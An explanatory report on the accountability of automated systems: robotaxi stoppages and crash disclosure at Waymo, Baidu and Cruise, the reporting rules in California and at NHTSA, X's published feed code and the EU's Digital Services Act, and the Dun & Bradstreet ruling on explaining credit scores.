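On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on main roads. It affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

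Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stoppage. The company's cars could already handle dark traffic lights by treating them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm the choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer while traffic built up behind them.

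Waymo did not disclose how many requests it received, how many people were on duty or how long the cars waited. The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more, so delays were clearly widespread. Dividing that count by Waymo's 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because the 7,000 includes only successful crossings and a car can stop for other reasons.

During power outages in San Francisco, city dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie then contacted the company's chief executive to demand the cars' removal. Waymo's spokespeople instead said that its co-chief executive had kept a line of communication open with the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. In either account, the city had no dependable way to intervene.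 A personal call from the mayor is a poor means of control, and officials in a smaller town might not get through.

As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the software could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

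The software update seems to address the right problem. During the outage, many cars sent separate requests about much the same fact, that the lights had failed across a large area, and an operator can tell the whole fleet that once. The drawback is that people now check fewer crossings at junctions that are more confusing than usual. Waymo gave no figures on how well its cars manage without those checks.

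### Why requests pile up

An invented example, which doesn't use Waymo's numbers, shows how quickly a control centre can fall behind. A fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote assistants, who each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute for the whole fleet. The assistants are then busy only a quarter of the time, and a manager might well conclude that the centre has too many staff.

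Suppose a power failure causes each car to request remote assistance every 5 minutes. The assistants receive 200 requests a minute but still answer only 40, so the backlog grows by 160 a minute.

The growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *n* cars are waiting, the others send (1,000 − *n*)/5 requests a minute. The backlog levels off when this rate equals 40, at *n* = 800. Four-fifths of the fleet is then standing still. Each car waits about 20 minutes for an answer, drives for 5, and stops again.

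To keep up, the operator would need 100 assistants instead of 20 for an event that might happen once a year. It could also reduce the number of requests, as Waymo did with its update. If each car sent a request only every 25 minutes, the original 20 assistants could barely keep up.

A third option is to take cars out of service before the backlog forms. With 800 cars parked, the remaining 200 would send 40 requests a minute, which the assistants can answer. As many cars would be moving as in the jammed fleet, but the other 800 would be at the kerb instead of stopped in traffic lanes. A fleet could therefore have a circuit breaker that automatically sends cars to park once the queue passes a set length. It would have to act early, since about 500 cars in the example are waiting after five minutes.

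### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., and traffic officials and company staff went to the scene, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer's estimate of at least 100 cars.

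Some cars sat in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to a fuller version of the Reuters story on GDN Online. TechRadar's *I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me* describes a passenger who phoned for help repeatedly, was told each time that a specialist was on the way, and was still on the overpass when the order was cancelled after 10:30 p.m. Police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

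The police explanation, a suspected "system failure", does not identify what failed. A hundred cars are very unlikely to have developed separate faults on the same evening, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as a server, a network link or a software update. More remote assistants would have been little help if the cars could not receive or carry out instructions. In San Francisco, by contrast, the software could still drive, but there were too few assistants to respond to the cars' requests.

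The Next Web criticises the cars in the Wuhan stoppage for not pulling over. That is fair if they could still steer and sense their surroundings, but a more serious failure might have left them unable to do either. California requires manufacturers to describe what a car will do if it loses its communication link, and the Wuhan stoppage shows why that description should be more specific than saying the car will stop.

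China then suspended new licences for cars that can drive without a human on standby and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide. It limits how many more cars can fail at once but doesn't address the cars already on the road.

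### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

San Francisco's other large robotaxi company, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, lost its business after a crash on 2 October 2023. That August, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, had already allowed Cruise to operate commercially around the clock. Within days, its cars blocked emergency crews, got stuck at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

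On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The pedestrian landed in the path of a Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. It did so, dragging the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the software had not detected that a person was under the car.

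Cruise met officials the next day to discuss the crash. According to the DMV, the company showed the agency video only up to the car's first stop. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, concluded instead that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video, relying on it to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings.

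The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also required written reports of crashes. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too, and a bad internet connection cannot explain that. Three penalties followed in 2024:

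| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report |

As with Knight Capital, the penalties were small compared with the other losses. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a driver, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi service after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

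Cruise held the full recording of the crash and decided what to show regulators. Two agencies discovered the omission by comparing what they knew. A regulator with its own right to the data would not have had to rely on that lucky comparison.

### What companies must report in 2026

NHTSA has required crash reports since June 2021, when its Standing General Order named 108 manufacturers and operators, according to Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021). The current version of the order took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a document supporting a three-year extension, explains the changes. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer have to file an update within ten days. If they learn materially different information, they must correct certain fields of the report, including the narrative, within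 a month.

NHTSA argues that the one-day deadline kept staff on call at weekends, even though the agency's own follow-up often started days later. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. Such contact is less reassuring given that Cruise met NHTSA promptly after its crash but did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

In California, by contrast, the DMV announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not affect the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis.

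| | NHTSA's order | California DMV's rules for commercial robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, the car strikes a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing | The same report, also to the DMV |
| Minor crashes | Monthly, for example if damage probably exceeds $1,000 | The same report, also to the DMV |
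| Stops without a crash | Not covered | Quarterly, if a person has to retrieve or drive the car |
| Miles driven | Not covered | Quarterly |
| Calls from emergency officials | Not covered | Remote staff must answer within 30 seconds |
| Orders to clear an area | Not covered | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes |

The mileage reports are useful because crash totals are hard to judge without them. Companies reported 927 crashes nationally in the twelve months before the Assembly's hearing in June 2026, which could be a good or bad record depending on how far the cars drove. California will also keep its crash reports even if NHTSA withdraws the federal order.

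Every robotaxi must carry a recorder that saves sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This leaves a gap, because the dragging in the Cruise case happened after the first impact. The DMV can ask for more data, but it would help if the rule also required the recorder to save data from after the impact.

The reports on stopped cars are new, and the DMV previously learned of such incidents from social media and the news. The California State Assembly notes that San Francisco's transport authority had relied on emergency calls, which probably missed most cases because the stops happened late at night. Companies must now state how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at the same time.

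However, the definition covers only cars that cannot continue and need a person to retrieve or drive them. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote answer and then drives on would apparently not count. The Assembly's paper uses the December power cut as an example of the problem, but also says the Waymo cars eventually completed their trips. Many of the 1,593 stops might therefore go unreported.

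The emergency duties, in force since 1 July 2026, address what went wrong that day more directly. Police and fire crews must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice link in the car. Those staff must understand the car's situation and be able to immobilise the car, and either move it as instructed or let an official move it. But the time limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a company could answer every fire officer promptly while hundreds of its cars waited for advice.

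Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which marks an area that robotaxis must avoid, and the California DMV's announcement says that cars already inside must leave. The DMV's rules give the company two minutes to instruct its fleet, but a car stuck in traffic or waiting for help may be unable to follow the instruction.

Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence. A foreign licence counts, so companies can employ assistants abroad. Remote drivers must have held a licence for three years and have no negligent-driving points. The state limits the hours of remote heavy-truck drivers, but not of remote robotaxi drivers. A taxi driver at the wheel must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a 24-hour period, and there is no obvious reason why remote driving should be less tiring.

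California police can now issue a notice when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The California State Assembly notes that the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to report its own violation. The notice carries no set fine. Koopman, a critic interviewed in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, doubts that a few hundred dollars would matter to a big company and says the important thing is what happens after the notice is issued.

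The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, avoid certain areas or hours, or put a person back in the vehicle. In August 2023, it had to rely on Cruise's agreement for such restrictions. It can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

### Waymo's suit against the DMV

A regulator may hold information that the public never sees. Someone used California's public records law to request Waymo's application for a driverless permit from the state's DMV. The DMV let Waymo redact what the company considered trade secrets, but the requester objected. In January 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to stop it from releasing the redacted passages.

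Waymo argued that competitors could exploit details of how its cars handle certain emergencies, what they do when they reach conditions outside their permitted limits, when a human steps in, and how the company analysed some of its crashes. It also warned that companies would be less open with the DMV if they expected the agency to publish their submissions.

The case for disclosure was that people who share the road with robotaxis bear some of the risk without having agreed to it, and that outside engineers might notice weaknesses that Waymo and the DMV had missed. In February 2022 a Sacramento court granted Waymo an injunction against disclosure.

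Waymo had a reasonable claim to protect its engineering. But the failures in its service in December 2025 also involved emergencies and human support. Nobody can know whether outside readers of the application, written when the fleet was much smaller, would have foreseen the backlog. A company could still publish how many remote staff are on duty, how long cars wait for an answer and how large the queue is without showing competitors how its software drives.

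California now reviews the engineering itself more privately. An applicant must give the DMV a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its cars are safe enough, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it.

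## Social media feeds: published code, audits and researchers' access to data

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, whereas California's DMV reviews robotaxi companies' safety cases in private. A feed is the list of posts a user sees on opening the app, and a recommender system is the software that selects and orders them. X's recommender system is an AI network system because one AI model labels posts, another predicts how users will react to them, and other software combines the results.

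Problems in a social media feed are hard to notice because each user sees only their own feed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change in the software has favoured one political party or made posts on a topic hard to find.

### How a feed is put together

The notes that X (2026) published with its code describe a process with five main steps:

1. The system collects candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and searches the rest of the network for posts that match the user's past activity.
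2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.
3. A model called Phoenix estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying to it, or blocking its author.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.
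5. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed, after a last filter for spam, violence and deleted posts.

Phoenix is based on Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Its trained weights are numbers it has learned from data, unlike the ranking weights in step 4, which X chooses.

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. A user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry post about parking, the chances are 4% and 2%. A like has a weight of 1.

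| Weight of a reply | Photograph's score | Parking post's score | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.10 | Photograph |
| 27 | 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 | 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.58 | Parking post |

The order reverses once the reply weight passes 6. The posts, the user and the model are the same in both rows, and the user cannot tell that X changed the weight.

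### The first releases, 2023 to 2025

Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk said anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". But according to Social Media Today, the company withheld its training data and trained weights, along with code it thought might compromise users' safety and privacy or help bad actors. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, described the ranking code as missing its key parameters.

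Outsiders found ranking weights in a file accompanying Twitter's published code. One reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the author of the original post engaged with it. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for those who did not. This was valuable evidence that Twitter had linked payment to reach.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that platforms change such weights often. A published list is therefore useful only while the company keeps it current. X made just two substantive updates to this code, in July 2023 and September 2025.

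In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the second update, which brought the code to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the model, list or setting behind it. At 13 points they reached something X had not released. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, so the real weights had to come from settings X kept elsewhere.

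Grok had also begun to label posts as spam, violent or low quality. Readers of the code could see the filters that removed labelled posts, but not Grok's instructions or how it identified spam. In the 2023 code, researchers could at least see how X had built its abuse classifier.

Bekavac and Mayer also checked which parts of the code the feed still used. Files left over from 2023 contained 36 references to settings that no longer existed, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The released feed no longer reached those filters, so their presence in the code did not show that X was suppressing its competitors. The explicit boosts for subscribers were also no longer used. The ranking model still received the author's subscriber status, but the code didn't show how much difference it made.

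### What X released in 2026

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Musk had promised to release all the code that recommends posts and advertisements and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that this time X left out the ranking weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency and could not really be used to audit X. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

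X missed its four-week update schedule from the start. BeInCrypto reported in *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* that X had not updated the repository since January. After X added a miniature version of Phoenix on 15 May, outsiders could run the main steps on their own computers, but the miniature model may not rank posts the same way the full model does.

In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. Outside reviewers would also confirm that X was running the published code, according to *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026).

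The release of 13 August was much more useful than the earlier ones. X published its working ranking weights, under which copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari) reports that the published code grew 10 to 15 times larger. X withheld the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers might learn to evade them. The filters are therefore public, but the predictions they use remain partly hidden, much as Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code.

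Before publishing the code, X showed it to outside researchers, who trained and ran Phoenix themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the published code works, but it does not confirm that X's servers run the same code. Musk had promised that reviewers would check this.

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the release should let people determine for themselves whether X is fair and whether it has "shadowbanned" them, meaning quietly reduced their reach. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, the company wants criticism of the code and says it will listen. To help users check for shadowbans, X added a page called "Under the Hood", where they can download the labels on their account and recent posts. The pilot is open to randomly selected accounts that are at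 least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month.

Users benefit from knowing about a label that limits their visibility, because they may want to dispute it. The fairness of such labels is harder to check, because this requires comparing many accounts and each user can download only their own file.

### What code can and cannot show

Even a complete and current release would not fully show how the feed behaves in use. Phoenix bases its predictions on each user's history, so the same code gives two people different feeds. One party's posts can spread further than another's even if no rule mentions politics. Anyone can read the weight given to replies in the code, but its effect depends on how millions of people respond. If angry posts attract more replies, a high weight will favour them, and authors who notice will probably write more of them. Users' replies then become part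 of the history that Phoenix uses for its next predictions.

Published code can show that a platform has a rule more reliably than it can show that the platform lacks one. In X's 2025 code, Grok could label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment beside the label, it was only for metrics and did not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released code to contradict this. But the software could also record how many posts of each kind a user had received, and they could not tell whether X had switched this on or which unreleased systems read the records.

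An auditor with access to the live system could settle some of these questions quickly. X could measure how much a subscription helps by scoring the same posts twice, once with the author marked as a subscriber and once without. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask for this kind of test under European law.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and places extra duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its rules on feeds require platforms to give different information to different audiences.

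| Article | Audience | What a very large platform must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Users | The main ranking criteria, in plain language, in the terms and conditions |
| 38 | Users | At least one version of the feed that does not use profiling |
| 34 and 35 | Regulators, and later the public | An assessment of the risks its service creates, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and minors, and measures to reduce them |
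| 37 | Independent auditors, then regulators and the public | A yearly audit at the platform's expense |
| 40 | Regulators and researchers | Data, and for regulators an explanation of how the recommender system works |

Profiling here means using personal data to predict what someone will like. A list of the latest posts from accounts the user follows does not require profiling.

Article 40 gives researchers two routes. For public data, such as posts and the number of likes, they can apply directly to the platform. For non-public data, which might include records of the posts the system showed each user, they must apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study the risks listed in the Act. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal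 request. The detailed rules for the second route took effect only on 29 October 2025.

Article 40 doesn't exclude source code, though the Act doesn't mention it. For most research on feeds, records of what users saw would probably be more valuable than the code, because they also reflect how users' own behavior shaped what they were shown.

### The Commission's decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three grounds. X's blue checkmark deceives users because it suggests that X has verified an account, when anyone can buy the checkmark. X's public archive of advertisements is not transparent enough for outsiders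 to examine. X also failed to give researchers access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's application procedure was full of obstacles.

None of this concerned how X ranks posts. But X was publishing ranking code while blocking the data researchers needed to test the ranking's effects, and the data mattered more to them.

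The Commission set a lower fine than observers had expected and did not count the revenues of Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would change the checkmark, and 90 to remedy the other two breaches.

X responded by closing the Commission's advertising account, alleging that officials had misused a tool for posting advertisements. In February 2026, X appealed to the EU's General Court. It claims that the investigation was superficial and that the Commission made serious procedural errors and violated X's rights of defence.

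Researchers have also turned to national courts. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research organisation, access to public data about Hungary's election campaign. The ruling is encouraging, but a campaign lasts a few weeks, and few research groups can afford to sue for each dataset. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had also made public data too hard for researchers to obtain.

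The Commission turned to how X ranks posts in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into Grok and extended an earlier one to cover X's switch to a Grok-based feed. In these investigations, it can demand internal documents and explanations that X has not published.

### An experiment without the platform's cooperation

Researchers can also change what users see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, November 2025), Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Their 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence. If a post contained at least four of these, the extension moved it up or down the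 feed.

The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to an altered feed or a comparison group for ten days. Those who saw less of the hostile content felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The effect is small, but it appeared within days and did not clearly differ between supporters of the two parties.

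The design is strong because participants were randomly assigned to feeds, so differences between the groups probably came from the order of the posts. X did not have to approve the study, provide data or reveal its code. But the extension could rearrange only the posts that X had already sent to the browser, so the study could not test how X selects candidate posts or how X's ranking weights affect the feed. The extension also did not change the feeds of anyone outside the 1,256 participants, so the experiment could not measure whether authors would write differently if X changed the ranking for everyone.

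Researchers can run larger experiments when a platform cooperates, but the platform may change its system during the study. During the 2020 election, Meta let academics give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its usual ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison group may not have seen a typical feed. Piccardi and colleagues had less access, but they controlled their own intervention regardless of what X did to the rest of its system.

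### A feed setting that stays on

Users who learn how a feed works may want a different one, and Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act guarantees them an option that isn't based on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because this option was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and because the apps switched back to the profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section.

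On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in preliminary proceedings. It gave the company two weeks to offer Dutch users a choice of feed that was easy to find and to keep the chosen feed in place. If Meta failed to comply, it would face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The Netherlands was to hold a general election on 29 October, and the court considered users' ability to choose their own information especially important before a vote.

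Meta announced an appeal. It said that it had already made substantial changes to comply with the Act, and that such national proceedings threatened the EU's common system of rules. That is a fair concern, since courts in 27 countries could each require different menus. But the Dutch election was less than four weeks away, and a Commission case can take much longer than that. The one against X took two years from opening to fine.

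In ISO/IEC's terms, the setting is a control point, and Meta's apps took control away from the user by resetting the setting without a request. The reset is also misleading, because a user who has switched profiling off may reasonably believe that it is still off.

Users can accept the profiled feed or turn it off, but they cannot, for example, keep the recommendations and lower the weight given to replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in 2023 that platforms should offer more explicit and intuitive controls. X already calculates a separate probability for each type of reaction, so letting users adjust a few weights seems technically feasible, although many people would probably never change them.

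### Gaming, privacy and secrecy

Platforms argue that people who know the rules will exploit them. If a copied link counts 40 times as much as a like, marketers can ask followers to copy links, or pay others to do it. The Knight First Amendment Institute replied that platforms can detect such manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it, so the risk is not in principle an argument against transparency. X withheld its ranking weights for security reasons in January but published them in August, which also weakens the argument for keeping such weights secret.

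The argument for secrecy is stronger for spam and abuse detection. A spammer with a copy of the detector could rewrite a message in private until it passed, and X would see only the successful version. Keeping those models from the public is reasonable, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could still measure how often they remove legitimate posts.

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing the data. Records of what people read and liked can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and removing names often fails to hide who they are. The Act therefore requires researchers to show that they can protect non-public data, and a coordinator can require them to work in a secure environment where they cannot copy the data. The objection is much weaker for sharing posts and like counts that anyone can already see, which were the data at issue in the Commission's decision.

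Companies also regard ranking methods as trade secrets, and a competitor could learn from them. As Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders who see only the published code can't judge whether secrecy or security justifies leaving out a particular part. Under Article 40, a platform that receives a data request has 15 days to object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way of providing the information. The coordinator decides whether to accept the alternative.

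## A credit score and a trade secret: the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

EU data protection law, like the Digital Services Act, leaves disputes over trade secrecy to an outside authority or a court. These disputes can arise when a person asks why software turned them down, and many concern credit scores. One firm's software calculates a score from a person's data, and another firm's uses it to accept or refuse that person. The person deals with the second firm, which may not know how the first calculated the score.

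The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. It began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator did so because Bisnode, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its reasoning. The firm went to court and claimed that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her any more.

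Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found this insufficient. After the ruling, the firm still told her nothing new. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK took the city to court.

The information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK also seemed to be wrong. It showed a very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To check this information, she would also need other people's results for comparison. *Dun & Bradstreet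 Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion of the advocate general advising the EU court, gives the number as at least 25 comparable profiles, not anonymised. CK would then have seen other people's personal data as well as the firm's method.

### What the Court decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the CJEU ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A scoring firm therefore can't avoid the duty to provide this information by pointing out that another company refused the contract.

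The 2025 judgment sets out what the firm has to do:

1. It must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
2. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula does not meet this test, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The complexity of the calculation is no excuse for giving no explanation.
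3. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
4. If the firm believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must hand that information to the competent authority or court.
5. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person receives.

A formula fails as an explanation because the GDPR also entitles people to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. A page of coefficients would be complete, but CK might still not know whether her address or an old bill had counted against her. In Burrell's terms, publishing the formula removes the secrecy but leaves the problem of technical literacy.

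The last two steps changed Austrian law, which had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that a member state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance. A firm cannot settle the matter by calling information secret, either. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known among people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the firm has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The GDPR also binds the authorities' staff to professional secrecy, which addresses the fear of leaks that American trading firms had raised.

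The Vienna court was also concerned that a firm could give a false explanation. The CJEU's answer is only partly satisfying. If the real profile differed from what CK was told, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference, and she can demand the profile itself. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so a person in her position may receive a clear explanation that she cannot verify. She then depends on an authority or judge with the time and expertise to check it for her.

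### Two letters to an applicant

Suppose an invented applicant, Anna Gruber, scores 33 out of 100 and a phone company refuses her. This reply would fail the test:

> We calculated your score with a recognised statistical method, in which socio-demographic factors have equal weight. The formula is S = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + b<sub>12</sub>x<sub>12</sub>. The values of b<sub>0</sub> to b<sub>12</sub> are trade secrets.

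This one should pass:

> We gave you a score of 33 out of 100 and sent it to your phone company on 4 May 2026. The company refuses applicants who score below 40. Everyone starts with 50 points. You lost 20 because of an unpaid bill for €180 from March 2024, and 9 because you moved house three times in two years. You gained 12 because you have paid your credit card on time for six years. Without the unpaid bill you would have scored 53 and passed. With one move instead of three you would have scored 39, which is still too low. If the bill is not yours, you can send us proof and a member of staff will review your case.

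Gruber now knows that the bill is worth disputing and that the house moves are not. The letter also reveals several of the firm's point values, and a competitor who collected enough such letters could rebuild a simple scoring model. Collecting them is feasible, since the Austrian privacy group noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people in a campaign about another credit agency, CRIF, according to the blog datenschutz notizen. A firm worried about this could give the point values to the authority and argue for sending Gruber only the results with and without the bill. She would still know what to dispute.

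### How courts and authorities have applied it

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to representatives of the financial services industry within two weeks of the judgment. It said that a generic description would probably not be enough, that the answer must address the person's own case, and that it could fine firms that didn't comply.

German courts had to change their position more, because in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had allowed Schufa to keep the weights in its formula secret. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how and with what weight, even if it claims trade secrecy. This goes somewhat further than the CJEU, which left trade secrets to be weighed case by case.

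The Wiesbaden case that led to the 2023 Schufa judgment shows why a score alone is a poor explanation. Schufa had given a bank a score of about 86% for a loan applicant. That sounds good, but according to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, Schufa classed it as a "considerably increased to high risk". Hesse's data protection authority considered Schufa's answers sufficient and refused to act. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court disagreed and required the authority to make Schufa explain the score properly, PPC Land reports.

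Authorities have also begun to penalise firms. In September 2025 Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 because it had answered rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate (HmbBfDI, 2025). The regulator had reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted it.

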